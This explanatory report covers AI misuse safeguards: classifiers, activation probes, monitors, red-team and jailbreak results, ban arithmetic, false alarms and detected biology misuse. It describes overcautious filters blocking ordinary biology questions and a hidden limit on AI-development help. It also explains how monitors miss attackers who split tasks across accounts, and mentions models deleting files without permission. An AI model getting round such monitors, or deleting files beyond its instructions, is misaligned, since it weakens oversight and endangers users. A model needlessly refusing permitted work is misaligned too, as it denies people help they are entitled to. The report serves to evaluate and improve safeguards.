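OpenAI first published dedicated tests for under-18s in August 2026, according to its *GPT-5.6 August Updates*. Astra scored higher than GPT-5.6 Sol in all six categories, with the largest gains on eating disorders and on dangerous challenges and restricted goods. These tests assume that OpenAI has already identified the user as under 18. If it mistakes a 15-year-old for an adult, the model applies the adult rules, no matter how well it has learned the rules for minors.

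### How far to trust the developers' scores

The company that trains the model also writes the policy, chooses the questions and sets up the grading. If OpenAI's policy allows more laboratory detail than a biosecurity specialist would, an answer with that much detail still counts as safe. A mistake in the policy can therefore affect both the training and the test, and a model that has learned the mistake may still get an excellent score.

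The choice of questions makes scores hard to compare over time. OpenAI builds some of its tests around cases that its existing models handle badly, because those models had scored almost perfectly on the older tests. This is a sensible way to find remaining problems, but a low score does not show how often ordinary users see a bad answer. The tests also favor a new model over the ones whose failures supplied the questions.

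For the August update to GPT-5.6, OpenAI ran its capability tests at the highest reasoning level and its safety tests at the lowest levels, since most people use the model that way. But a determined attacker would probably choose the setting that makes the model most capable.

Most of these tests also grade one answer or one conversation at a time. OpenAI's list of cyber threats includes users who spread a harmful project over several sessions or accounts so that each step looks acceptable. A model could follow the policy at every step and still help complete the project.

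Many of the scores measure the model without its other safeguards. This is the right way to test refusal training, but it understates how well the whole product protects against misuse. OpenAI trains Astra's biology refusals separately from its classifiers so that the two are less likely to fail on the same requests. To check whether this works, a tester would have to run the classifiers on the dangerous requests that Astra answers and count how many they block.

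## Experiments on classifiers that screen requests and answers

In an experiment on an earlier Claude model, refusal training did little against the attackers Anthropic recruited, but classifiers made a large difference. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) tried a sample of the attackers' prompts on several versions of the system. A model without refusal training gave substantial harmful detail in about 16% of cases, compared with about 14% for the ordinary model. A classifier that checked requests cut the rate to 2%, and a second one that checked answers cut it to 0.5%.

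Together, the two classifiers stopped about 96% of the harmful answers that refusal training had let through, so these layers don't always fail on the same requests. But the figures are averages over every prompt in the sample, including clumsy ones, and a determined attacker needs only one prompt that works.

### Building a constitutional classifier

Anthropic starts with the classifier's constitution, a list in ordinary language of what is allowed and what is blocked. For chemical weapons, the allowed list includes explaining high-school chemistry and listing common medicines. The blocked list includes acquiring restricted chemicals, purifying them and scaling up their production. The allowed list reduces false positives, because a classifier trained only on weapons questions might block anything that mentions a chemical reaction.

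A helpful-only model then writes requests and answers in each category. Software translates and rewords these examples and disguises some in the style of known jailbreaks, so that the classifier learns to recognise the same request in many forms. Anthropic adds harmless examples collected from contractors. If a new danger appears, the company can change the list and generate new examples, which is much quicker than waiting for real users to make such requests.

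The next step is to train language models on the labelled examples. In the 2025 design, one classifier reads the request and the other reads the answer as the main model writes it. After every token (a word or part of a word), the second classifier estimates how likely the finished answer is to be harmful. If the estimate rises above a chosen cut-off, the system stops the answer.

Suppose the cut-off is 0.6 and the scores after the first four tokens are 0.1, 0.3, 0.7 and 0.2. The answer stops at the third token, so the low fourth score doesn't matter. During training, Sharma and colleagues therefore moved towards using the highest score so far as the classifier's prediction at each token. They did this gradually because using the maximum from the beginning can make training unstable.

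The researchers tried many pairs of cut-offs for the two classifiers. They chose the pair that caught the most jailbreaks while keeping false positives (harmless requests that were blocked) under limits they had set. One limit allowed at most half a percentage point more false positives on longer conversations from a public collection of chats.

### Results from two different systems

The best-known numbers from the 2025 experiments describe two different systems. The first was a prototype that covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic invited 405 people to attack it by trying to get answers to ten forbidden questions, and about 183 took an active part. The company offered up to $15,000 for a successful report and paid $95,000 in total.

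The testers spent an estimated 4,720 hours on the task (plausible range 3,242 to 7,417). None of their 113 reports answered all ten questions with even half the detail that an unguarded model would give. When Sharma and colleagues required about as much detail as the unguarded model gave, no tester answered more than six questions, even across several reports. One report had seemed to succeed completely, but it relied on a programming error that let some text through after the classifier had flagged the answer.

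The prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, which was far too much for a real product. The researchers then built a second system with smaller classifiers, a longer list of allowed content and a blocked list that covered only chemical weapons. On a random sample of 5,000 real conversations, the second system raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points. It used 23.7% more computation than the model alone.

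The evidence that this second system was robust came from automated attacks rather than human testers. These attacks succeeded 86% of the time against a model with refusal training alone and less than 5% of the time against one with the classifiers. The thousands of hours of human testing therefore don't show that a system with so few extra refusals can resist skilled people.

The low refusal rate also depends on the classifier's narrow subject, chemical weapons. When Sharma and colleagues used the improved method with the prototype's longer list of weapons, it wrongly refused about 1.74% of real traffic. Even the chemical-weapons version affected people who asked about chemistry more noticeably than users in general.

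Sharma and colleagues used a simple model to estimate how much partial protection helps. Suppose a project has ten steps, and an attacker has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each one. If the steps are independent, the chance of getting ten detailed answers is 0.6 to the power of 10, or about 0.6%. This estimate overstates the protection if the attacker can keep trying or can manage with a vaguer answer.

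But in a public challenge soon afterward, 339 people got past the classifiers on the first of eight questions, according to Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025). Four of them went on to answer all eight, after about 50 hours each on average. Anthropic also warned that the classifiers in its products might be weaker than the ones tested, because they were smaller and tuned to block fewer harmless requests.

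### Why most flags are wrong

When harmful conversations are rare, even an accurate filter can produce mostly false alarms. Suppose a company handles 10 million conversations, of which 100 are harmful, and its filter catches 95% of the harmful ones and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest. The filter would flag 95 harmful conversations and about 10,000 harmless ones, so fewer than 1 in 100 flags would be correct.

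This happens because harmless conversations outnumber harmful ones by about 100,000 to 1. If 10,000 of the 10 million conversations were harmful, about half of the same filter's flags would be correct. A company that doesn't know how common misuse is can't tell how likely a flag is to be correct.

Suppose the company adds a second check that looks only at the flagged conversations and keeps 95% of the correct flags and 2% of the false ones. The company then catches 90 of the 100 harmful conversations with 200 false alarms, so about 31% of the remaining flags are correct. The table also shows a first filter with a lower cut-off, which catches 99% of harmful conversations but flags 1% of harmless ones. All the numbers are invented.

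| Arrangement | Harmful conversations caught, of 100 | False alarms | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict filter alone | 95 | 10,000 | 0.9% |
| Strict filter, then second check | 90 | 200 | 31% |
| Looser filter alone | 99 | 100,000 | 0.1% |
| Looser filter, then second check | 94 | 2,000 | 4.5% |

With one filter, lowering the cut-off catches 4 more harmful conversations and causes 90,000 more false alarms, or 22,500 for each extra catch. With the second check in place, the same change causes fewer than 500 false alarms for each extra catch. The real number would probably be higher, because the conversations that only a looser filter catches are likely to be ambiguous, and the second check may also get them wrong.

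The second check can be slow and use a lot of compute because it runs on 10,000 or 100,000 conversations instead of 10 million. But it cannot recover anything the first filter missed. It therefore makes sense to start with a loose filter that takes little compute, then use a more accurate one.

Given this arithmetic, a single flag may justify withholding one answer, but it is a poor reason to close an account. Repeated flags are better evidence of misuse, though weaker than they seem, because some users set off more false alarms than others. A toxicologist may trigger the filter every day for innocent reasons, while most users never trigger it.

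### The 2026 successor

The original classifiers each read only half of the conversation. A classifier that reads only the answer cannot tell whether "Heat it gently for two hours" comes from a soup recipe or from instructions for a weapon. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that attackers had learned to exploit this gap. Its system replaces the classifier for requests with an *exchange classifier*, which reads the answer together with the request that led to it.

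Testers found serious flaws in the new system about half as often per attempt, but it needed 50% more computation. To reduce this, the researchers added a smaller classifier that checked all traffic and sent only about a tenth of it to the larger one. Together with other improvements, this cut the system's computation by more than a factor of five without making serious flaws easier to find.

The last change was to make the first check require almost no extra computation. As a language model processes text, it produces long lists of numbers, called activations, which it uses to compute the next token and then normally discards. A *linear probe* multiplies each of these numbers by a learned weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a score. The score is σ(w·a + b), where a is the activations, w is the weights, b is a constant, and σ is a function that converts any number to one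 between 0 and 1.

The probe takes little computation because it reuses what the main model has already computed. For an open model with 27 billion parameters, Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe needs about 377,000 calculations per token. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters would need about 8 billion, more than 20,000 times as many.

Two training details made the probe much more accurate. The researchers averaged its results over 16 tokens so that one odd word could not set it off. They also gave the most weight to the points where the probe rated harm most likely. Otherwise, the probe would learn to treat harmless opening sentences as suspicious because they appear in bad answers as well as good ones.

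In the finished system, the probe checks all traffic and sends suspicious exchanges to a separate classifier. The final score gives the probe a weight of 0.55 and the classifier a weight of 0.45. This works better than combining two separate classifiers because the scores of a probe and a classifier differ more than the scores of two classifiers. This suggests that safeguards of different kinds are less likely to make the same mistakes. However, the probe flags harmless scientific requests more often.

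| System | Computation (original design = 100) | Serious flaws found | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for requests and answers | 100 | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then large one | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and classifier together | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

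An attack counted as a serious flaw if it got answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions, each with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give. In about 1,736 hours of testing, testers found one such flaw in the final system and no attack that worked on all eight questions.

The evidence for lower cost is much stronger than the evidence for better protection. At the rate for the third-row system, testers would have expected to find one or two flaws in 198,000 attempts, so finding one is no sign of improvement. At the original design's rate, they would have expected only three or four, and would still have found one or none by chance about one time in nine. The paid testing programme had found no universal jailbreaks for the third system, but outside experts did, using automated tools and a lot of effort.

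According to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, the final system adds roughly 1% to computation and reduces refusals of harmless requests by 87%. The 87% comes from comparing a refusal rate of 0.05% with the 0.38 percentage points from 2025. Refusals were only about a third lower than with the updated version of the original design in the table, and slightly higher than with the third system.

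Anthropic measured the 0.05% refusal rate by running the system in the background on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 during December 2025. The probe sent about 5.5% of that traffic to the second stage. At these rates, 10 million exchanges would lead to 550,000 closer checks and 5,000 refusals. If 100 of the 10 million exchanges were harmful, at most 2% of the refusals would be correct.

### OpenAI's monitors for GPT-6 Astra

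OpenAI also checks Astra's traffic in two stages, but its first stage has a simpler task. A fast classifier detects whether a conversation concerns biology, chemistry or cybersecurity. If it does, a slower model that OpenAI calls a safety reasoner compares the answer with a written list of threats and blocks the answer if the risk is high. A student's question about how vaccines work would probably go to the safety reasoner, which should then let the answer through.

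Anthropic's first stage looks for signs of harm or a jailbreak, which are harder to recognise than a topic. OpenAI's topic classifier probably sends more innocent conversations to the compute-heavy second stage, but it may also be less likely to miss a dangerous request that looks innocent. It can still miss a request if the attacker disguises the subject.

OpenAI also uses *activation classifiers*, which monitor the model's internal activity much as Anthropic's probes do. If the activity suggests that harmful content may be coming, the system pauses the answer on the user's screen while a separate check examines it. The answer then resumes or stops permanently. OpenAI uses this system for higher-risk cases. The company has to train new classifiers for every model because each model's internal patterns are different.

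The monitors are stricter than Astra's refusal training. For example, they can block help with troubleshooting an experiment on a respiratory virus even if Astra would have answered. OpenAI can relax this restriction for vetted biologists without training another model.

OpenAI introduced activation classifiers with GPT-5.6 Sol and said at the time that Sol's cyber safeguards blocked roughly ten times more potentially harmful activity than those of previous models. This figure is hard to interpret because "potentially harmful" activity can include a lot of legitimate work. The safeguards may have stopped more attackers, interrupted more professionals, or both.

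SecureBio, an outside tester, tried Astra with its safeguards on. The model refused 82.9% of the requests that SecureBio thought it should refuse, compared with 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol. But it also refused or failed to answer 4.7% of harmless requests, up from 1%. Some of the missed refusals may reflect disagreement between SecureBio and OpenAI about what is dangerous.

### Falling back to a weaker model

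In Anthropic's own apps, fallback makes a false alarm less damaging because the user still gets an answer. According to Anthropic, developers who connect to Fable 5 directly get a refusal with a stated reason unless they turn on fallback. If a developer overlooks this option, their app may stop working when a filter raises a false alarm.

Even in the apps, one false alarm can affect the rest of a conversation. The app stays on the weaker model until the user switches back. Anthropic warns that the filter may trigger again after that, because the original request is still in the conversation. Editing that request often helps. OpenAI leaves more of the choice to users, who can retry a blocked GPT-5.6 prompt on a weaker model in ChatGPT or its coding tool, Codex.

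Falling back to a weaker model protects the public only if that model lacks the dangerous ability, and weaker models keep improving. Claude Opus 5.5 rivals Mythos 5.1 on cyber tests, so it would be a poor fallback for dangerous requests. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* explains that Opus 5 and Opus 5.5 now themselves fall back to the older Opus 4.8. Opus 4.8 has filters too, and if they also block the request, the user has to reword it.

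### What a safety margin buys

Anthropic creates its safety margin by setting the cut-offs low. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the margin catches more harmful requests and limits what someone can gain from a minor jailbreak.

Suppose clearly harmful requests score at least 0.6, but the company sets the cut-off at 0.3 to leave a margin. A user then finds a trick that lowers every score by 0.2. A request that scored 0.4 gets through, but it was probably harmless anyway. A request that scored 0.8 drops to 0.6, and the filter still blocks it. With a cut-off of 0.6, the same trick would have let through a harmful request that scored 0.7. A stronger trick that lowered every score by 0.6 would let through the request that scored 0.8 with either cut-off.

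These numbers are invented, but they show why a report that someone has "jailbroken" a model can mean very little. They also show why the margin has a serious drawback, since it consists almost entirely of requests the company would prefer to allow, such as searches for software flaws that other tools can already find.

Anthropic set a much larger margin for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. In June 2026, a new cyber classifier made false alarms more common in ordinary programming. Anthropic narrowed the biology margin in August.

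### Long tasks, private data and missing controls

A cyberattack can begin with many steps that look like routine programming, whereas a harmful answer about chemistry may be obvious within a few sentences. In one test, Fable 5 tried to turn known browser flaws into working exploits. Its filters flagged 407 of 410 attempts, but only after an average of 27 turns. Despite this high detection rate, an attacker could still get some useful work out of the model before the block.

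A monitor has to look at more than one conversation at a time to catch attackers who divide a task among several conversations or accounts. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the company improved its safeguards' ability to use information from several conversations for Astra, and it gives its monitors more context for users it considers high-risk. The extra context helps most after an account has aroused suspicion, so it does much less against someone who uses a new account for every step.

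Businesses that build apps on OpenAI's models create a similar problem. If they attach an identifier to each customer's requests, OpenAI can act against one person without cutting off the whole app. Otherwise, thousands of users may look like a single account, and OpenAI may have to either tolerate one attacker or interrupt service for everyone.

Reviewing conversations afterwards can be more accurate than screening them live, because nobody is waiting for an answer and the company can use larger classifiers. However, it requires stored records, and OpenAI does not keep the conversations of some business customers, who have Zero Data Retention agreements. A hospital may have good reasons to want such an agreement, but a monitor then cannot compare the hospital's new requests with its earlier ones.

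A monitor may detect a problem too late to prevent it. OpenAI runs a separate monitor for *misalignment*, here meaning actions the model takes outside the user's instructions, such as deleting files without permission. The monitor runs alongside the model instead of approving each action first, so some damage may occur before it intervenes.

The misalignment monitor's capabilities also vary by product. In ChatGPT and Codex, it can pause a task and ask the user to review it. In OpenAI's Responses API, an interface for software developers, some requests aren't linked to earlier ones. The monitor can send an alert about such a request but cannot reconstruct the whole task or pause it automatically. OpenAI doesn't use the monitor for Astra in Chat Completions, another developer interface, where the model cannot reason and use tools at the same time.

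The misuse monitors cover all conversations, so these gaps don't let an attacker avoid them. But OpenAI warns that Astra's safeguards may slow or stop legitimate tasks, including some with no obvious connection to cybersecurity and some that just run for a long time. A programmer who leaves Astra working overnight may find that it stopped after an hour.

Classifiers also protect only against misuse in the subjects that developers train them to recognise. Fable 5's extra filters block many biology and security answers, but they made no measurable difference on Anthropic's tests of everyday harms such as fraud and harassment. Without Anthropic's usual safety instructions, Fable 5 responded harmlessly to 96.9% of harmful requests in these tests, and Mythos 5, which lacks the extra filters, to 97.1%.

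## Adversarial tests: how much effort it takes to get past the safeguards

Companies pay people and build programs to attack their own safeguards, which is called red-teaming. In 2026, one firm's testers spent about 74 hours on Claude Fable 5.1 without finding a universal jailbreak. Finding one for xAI's Grok 4.5 cost about $58, according to *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) by Timm, Struppek and colleagues. The UK government's testers have reported finding universal jailbreaks in every system they tried.

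### What testers measure

The simplest measure is the success rate, the share of attacks that get a forbidden answer. Testers may also record how much effort an attack takes in hours, requests, computation or money. A third measure is breadth, or how many different forbidden requests the same attack works on. Testers can also check whether the answers are still useful.

People who use the word "jailbreak" often have only one of these measures in mind. Soon after Fable 5 launched, a hacker claimed to have jailbroken it, and Anthropic said this was not a real jailbreak, according to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*. Such disputes are hard to settle unless both sides agree on how much help an attacker has to get, and on how many subjects, to count as a jailbreak. Anthropic has since drafted a severity scale that takes breadth and usefulness into account.

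The quality of the answers matters because a complicated jailbreak can make a model worse at the task, which researchers call the *jailbreak tax*. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a study done at Anthropic, measured this effect by applying 28 jailbreaks to five sets of science questions. Most of the jailbreaks came from experienced testers who had attacked real products.

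When jailbroken, Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, lost an average of 33.1% of its score, while Claude Opus 4.6, set to reason for as long as possible, lost 7.7%. The jailbroken Opus 4.6 still did better on all five test sets than Claude Sonnet 4.5 did without a jailbreak. So an attacker may gain more from jailbreaking a strong model than from using a weaker one that needs no jailbreak.

The strongest attack in the study got 92–100% of 25 harmful biology requests past Anthropic's classifiers, depending on the model, and reduced the model's scores by less than 5%. The loss may be larger on long projects, since some of the jailbreaks reduced performance by an average of 40% in a preliminary test on a task with many steps. Zhu and colleagues still advise companies not to count on this loss of performance when they argue that a model is safe.

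### The model alone and the whole product

Some tests attack only the model, with its classifiers and other filters switched off, to estimate how much protection would remain if the filters missed a request. In OpenAI's test of known jailbreaks, GPT-6 Astra resisted 98.2% of the prompts on severe biological risks, compared with 10.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. On cyber prompts, Astra resisted 91.5% and Sol resisted 59%.

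Sol's score looks alarming, but OpenAI had built the prompts to defeat earlier models, and the public has never used Sol without its filters.

Even small changes to a product can affect how well its safeguards work. In Anthropic's tests, the safety instructions on its website raised the share of harmful requests that Fable 5.1 handled harmlessly from 94.67% to 99.53%. Readers therefore learn little from a headline that "Fable" failed a test unless it specifies which version the testers attacked.

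### What the developers found

OpenAI also attacked Astra with the model's safeguards on. Testers tried old jailbreaks, varied them systematically and ran automated searches for new ones. One measured part of this work took about 200,000 Nvidia A100 GPU-hours, or more than eight days on a thousand such chips. The figure covers only the computation Astra used to respond, so the full effort was larger.

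None of the old cyber jailbreaks or their variations produced a successful exploit on OpenAI's benchmark, but the searches did find new jailbreaks that got Astra to help develop exploits. OpenAI has added countermeasures and is still testing them.

The GPU-hours show how much searching OpenAI did, but OpenAI doesn't say how many it took to find each jailbreak. Its testers could read Astra's private reasoning and the internal safety policies, which should have made weaknesses easier to find. An outsider would probably need more effort for the same search, although a better attack program could reduce it.

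OpenAI also hired four private red-teaming firms. They had more information than an ordinary user, including which layer of the safeguards had blocked a request. None found a jailbreak that met OpenAI's severity criteria, which required it to unlock behaviour that OpenAI's policies forbid and leave the model able to do the task well. The firms may still have found jailbreaks that were too narrow to count or that made the answers too much worse.

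Anthropic's tests of Fable 5.1 concentrated on cyberattacks.

| Tester | Effort | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's automated attacker | Up to 400 calls to the model per session, eight runs per model | About as robust as Fable 5 |
| Trajectory Labs | About 74 hours and more than 6,500 requests | No universal jailbreak; no complete working exploit from Fable 5.1 alone |
| 10a Labs | More than 6,700 automated and manual prompts | No output that an attacker could turn into a weapon |
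| Gray Swan | An automated attacker on 24 pieces of flawed code and 200 questions | No working exploit; useful answers to 2 of 100 dual-use questions and none of 100 harmful ones |

Anthropic's automated attacker must complete a concrete task in an isolated test environment, such as encrypting a victim's files, and software checks whether it succeeded. This is more reliable than asking a grader whether an answer looks dangerous, because code that looks dangerous may not run.

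The Trajectory Labs testers reported 11 possible breaks. Anthropic concluded that its policy allowed everything Fable 5.1 did in one of them, and that in the other ten the model answered only requests that were acceptable on their own. Four of those ten sessions still ended with a working exploit, but a less capable model had supplied the critical steps.

Anthropic expects that weaker models could have produced similar results without Fable 5.1. This is plausible because the flaws were already public, but testing it would require giving the same testers the same tasks with only weaker models. If the testers failed, Fable 5.1 would have contributed something important without breaking any rule.

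Companies choose and pay these testers, and they decide which findings count. Bug bounties, which pay anyone who reports a successful attack, bring in people with other ideas and a financial incentive to succeed. But their records of effort are rough. In the tests of Anthropic's 2026 classifiers, Cunningham and colleagues relied on participants' own reports of their hours. They also excluded requests from participants whom the classifiers blocked 5% of the time or less, because some people may have joined just to use the model.

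### What outsiders found

In July 2026, Timm and colleagues at FAR.AI, a research nonprofit, compared four companies' models. They collected 67 building blocks for jailbreaks, mostly adapted from public sources, and wrote software to combine them. They tried 1,000 random combinations and 500 expert-guided ones on each model. They counted a combination as universal if it worked on more than 75% of the harmful requests in at least one of five fields: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber threats.

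| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random combinations | Among 500 guided by experts | Average cost of finding one by random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | More than $14,000, if one exists |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | More than $14,000, if one exists |

The cost estimates are for an attacker who already has FAR.AI's software, so an amateur starting from nothing would have to spend more time or money. On Grok, about 6% of random combinations worked, compared with 77% of those guided by experts. The experts mostly exploited the same weak points more effectively rather than finding new ones.

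A newer model isn't always safer. Experts found ten universal jailbreaks for biology in Grok 4.3 and none in Grok 4.5, but in the other four fields they found about as many in Grok 4.5 as in Grok 4.3, or more.

FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) warns that a clean result is "not a certificate of safety". Timm and colleagues deliberately left out attacks that adapt to the model's responses. That omission seems large given the results of *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026), which ran automated attacks with 7,826 harmful requests and had a panel of three AI judges recheck every apparent success. Both models resisted most attacks, but adaptive attacks caused most of the failures.

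The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests safeguards with human experts, who can adapt as they go. AISI reported finding universal jailbreaks in every system it tested in its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, but the time its experts needed to find one for biological misuse rose 40-fold between two models released six months apart. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about AISI's work, Davies (2025) described an increase from 10 minutes to 7 hours.

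Companies protect some subjects better than others. Davies reported that getting past the safeguards took about 5 hours for biological misuse but 10 minutes for other harmful content. Davies also found that a model's general ability explained only about a tenth of the variation in how well models resisted jailbreaks. More capable models are not automatically more secure, so companies have to invest in safeguards separately.

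The hours an expert spends measure how long it takes to find a jailbreak, but using it afterwards may take seconds. If the expert publishes it, other people need no expertise to use it, at least until the company fixes the weakness.

Safeguards did much worse in July 2026 tests by Cisco, which makes network equipment and security software. *No AI model is fully resistant to bioweapon queries, Cisco found* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company's researchers obtained information about biological weapons from ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini within five turns of conversation. Their attempts succeeded up to 88% of the time, and no model resisted completely.

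With its safeguards on, Astra refused 82.9% of high-risk biology requests in SecureBio's test. SecureBio counted an answer as a refusal if a panel of AI models judged that it contained nothing of substance. According to SecureBio, the best systems on this test refuse more than 90% of such requests.

### Why the results seem to conflict

Astra resisted 98.2% of severe biology attacks without its filters in OpenAI's test, which covered requests that OpenAI's own policy clearly forbids. It refused 82.9% of SecureBio's requests with the filters on, but those were requests that SecureBio's own scientists considered too dangerous to answer. Because the tests used different requests, the lower figure doesn't show that the filters made Astra worse.

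Cisco's 88% figure may also reflect a different definition of harm. General facts about a disease once used as a weapon and detailed instructions for growing the pathogen are both "information about biological weapons". A test that counts both will find many more failures than one that counts only the instructions. Cisco's finding is good evidence that chatbots will discuss the subject with a persistent user, but weaker evidence that they would help someone build a weapon.

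Tests also differ in how reliably they can be graded. An AI grader may score confident nonsense as real help. Cyber tests avoid much of this problem when they require a working exploit, but nobody can safely test whether a biological answer works.

Two groups can reach opposite results on the same model because they put in different kinds of effort. Timm and colleagues, using FAR.AI's software, found no universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that AISI's experts did find one, and that it worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had given them. OpenAI may have changed the safeguards between the two tests, but the results would be compatible even if it hadn't, because FAR.AI's software recombined mostly public methods, while AISI's experts could invent new ones.

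"No universal jailbreak found" means that a given group of testers, with a given amount of time and access, found nothing that met their definition of a universal jailbreak. Under FAR.AI's definition, a method that worked on 70% of the requests in a field would not count as universal, though it would be very useful to an attacker.

### Why small failure rates matter

An attacker can try again after a failure. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

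1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each attempt independently has a probability p of getting past the safeguards, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, where (1 − p)ⁿ is the chance that every attempt fails. For p = 0.1% and n = 1,000, this is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%. If the company reduces p to 0.01%, the chance falls to about 10%, but an attacker who makes 10,000 attempts still has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once.

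None of the 1,000 random combinations tested on Fable 5 worked. By the same formula, if 0.3% of FAR.AI's possible combinations worked, there would be about a 5% chance that all 1,000 would fail. The test is therefore good evidence that fewer than 3 in 1,000 work. But FAR.AI's building blocks allow more than 100 million combinations, so a rate just under 0.3% could still mean about 300,000 that work. The experts' 500 failed attempts make such a large number less likely, but they cannot rule out a few working combinations.

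Real attempts are not independent. Repeating a request that a filter always blocks will never work, so 1,000 attempts may achieve no more than one. But an attacker who learns from each failure can raise p over time. The formula also assumes that nobody stops the attacker.

### What bans change

Suppose each attempt has a chance p of succeeding, and each failed attempt has a chance b of getting the account banned. The attacker's chance of succeeding before a ban is p ÷ (p + (1 − p)b), which is about 9% when p is 0.1% and b is 1%. Without bans, an attacker with unlimited attempts would almost certainly succeed. An attacker who opens a new account after each ban would need about seven accounts for an even chance of success.

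Every new account takes money or effort, especially if the company checks identities or asks for payment. A ban helps much less if the attacker can buy stolen accounts cheaply, or if the company notices misuse only when it reviews conversations weeks later. These numbers are invented, but they show why a company can gain more from detecting repeated attempts than from a small improvement in its filters. If the company doubled b to 2%, the attacker's chance per account would fall to about 5%, the same as if it had halved p.

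Account bans protect more if a weapon project needs many answers. OpenAI assumes that biological weapon projects do, but calls this a hypothesis. If a project needs 20 answers and each takes a separate lucky attempt, an attacker in the example above would lose about 200 accounts on average. A universal jailbreak removes most of this protection because the attacker can find it once and use it for all 20 answers.

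The answers also have to be correct. If a jailbroken model gets each of 20 independent answers right 95% of the time, the chance that all 20 are right is 36%. An attacker who can spot the mistakes can ask again. In cybersecurity, running the code is often enough to spot them, and a single working exploit may do serious damage. In biology, finding a mistake may take weeks in a laboratory.

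## Records from products in use: false alarms, detected misuse and lawsuits

A ban works only if the company notices the misuse, and filters also block legitimate users. Companies' records show both problems. In May 2026, Anthropic banned the operator of a service that gave virologists covert access to Claude, but the operator returned within days. In June, the filters Anthropic launched with Fable 5 blocked almost every biology question.

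### What false alarms cost legitimate users

Anthropic knew its filters would annoy people. At the launch, Dianne Penn, a head of product management at Anthropic, told Axios that the company was being "deliberately more conservative" and that needless fallbacks should become rarer. Two months later, Anthropic retrained the biology filter, which reduced biology fallbacks by about 85% in the company's tests across its products.

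That is a large reduction, but from a very high rate. If the original filter sent 95 of every 100 biology questions to the weaker model, about 14 would still go there after the change. Those 14 would mostly come from professionals in fields that are still restricted, such as toxicology. Anthropic says Fable 5 isn't yet usable for professional biology research or drug development. At launch it cost twice as much as the company's Opus models, so these researchers had little reason to pay for it.

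Anthropic gives no matching figure for harmful requests that the new filter misses, saying only that the filter still generally catches harmful and dual-use biology. Without that figure, outsiders can't tell how much of the improvement came from a more accurate filter and how much from a more lenient one.

According to The Next Web's *‘Access versus catastrophe’*, blocked biology questions became a running joke. *It blocked us at 'hello'*, a press article from June 2026, reports complaints that Fable 5 refused harmless prompts. Developer Clay Merritt was angrier about the hidden limit on help with AI development.

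Anthropic estimated that this hidden limit would affect about 0.03% of traffic, in fewer than 0.1% of organisations. Within those organisations, the share of traffic affected could be much higher. If they produced 0.1% of all traffic, the limit would interfere with almost a third of their requests. If they used Claude more than most customers, the share would be lower.

The criticism came from open-source researchers and from AI safety experts who usually side with Anthropic, according to Fortune (2026). Anthropic apologised and decided to make the limit visible, but warned that users might see more false positives while it refined the filters.

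Complaints like these show which kinds of harmless requests get blocked, but not how often, because people rarely contact a newspaper about normal answers. Only the company can measure the rate across all its users, and it has to judge for itself which blocked requests were harmless.

### Five biology cases

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes misuse that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, including five cases of research that could have supported biological weapons. Anthropic withheld the names of the scientists, institutions and countries, and says it is not claiming that the scientists intended harm.

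| Who used Claude | What they were working on | What help they got |
|---|---|---|
| A service for dozens of life scientists in regions that Anthropic does not serve | A funding application for research at a military institute on making the chikungunya virus more transmissible | Filters blocked the application; Claude later helped edit the project's research documents |
| A researcher outside the US | How bird flu adapts to mammals | Weeks of help with planning, data analysis and editing, but only from Anthropic's weakest models |
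| A customer of a reseller | A funding application about how viruses related to smallpox evade the immune system | Claude Opus 5 drafted the whole application in about an hour |
| A researcher with state support | A catalogue of venom toxins and software for designing new ones, mainly as medicines | Filters let most of the work through |
| A researcher in a national programme | Redesigning toxins on a computer | Filters let most of the work through; Claude also helped write deliberately vague progress reports |

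Filters clearly blocked the main request only in the first case. In the second, they kept the researcher from using Anthropic's better models, and the company thinks the remaining help was mostly clerical. In the last three, Claude did much of what the users asked, and Anthropic banned the accounts afterwards. Headlines such as ABC News' *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of AI* (2026) could therefore give the false impression that filters stopped all this work.

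The filters missed the toxin research because Anthropic had designed them to keep beginners from making known weapons, but the researchers were trained scientists studying new molecules. The venom project also resembled the research that produced captopril, so a filter that blocked it would probably block legitimate drug research like that too. Anthropic therefore concludes that it should offer its most advanced biology abilities only to vetted users.

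In both toxin cases, Anthropic banned the researchers for using Claude from a region it does not serve. A scientist doing the same work in a permitted country might have kept their account. The bans are therefore weak evidence that Anthropic can recognise dangerous biology, though they show that it can find people who hide their location.

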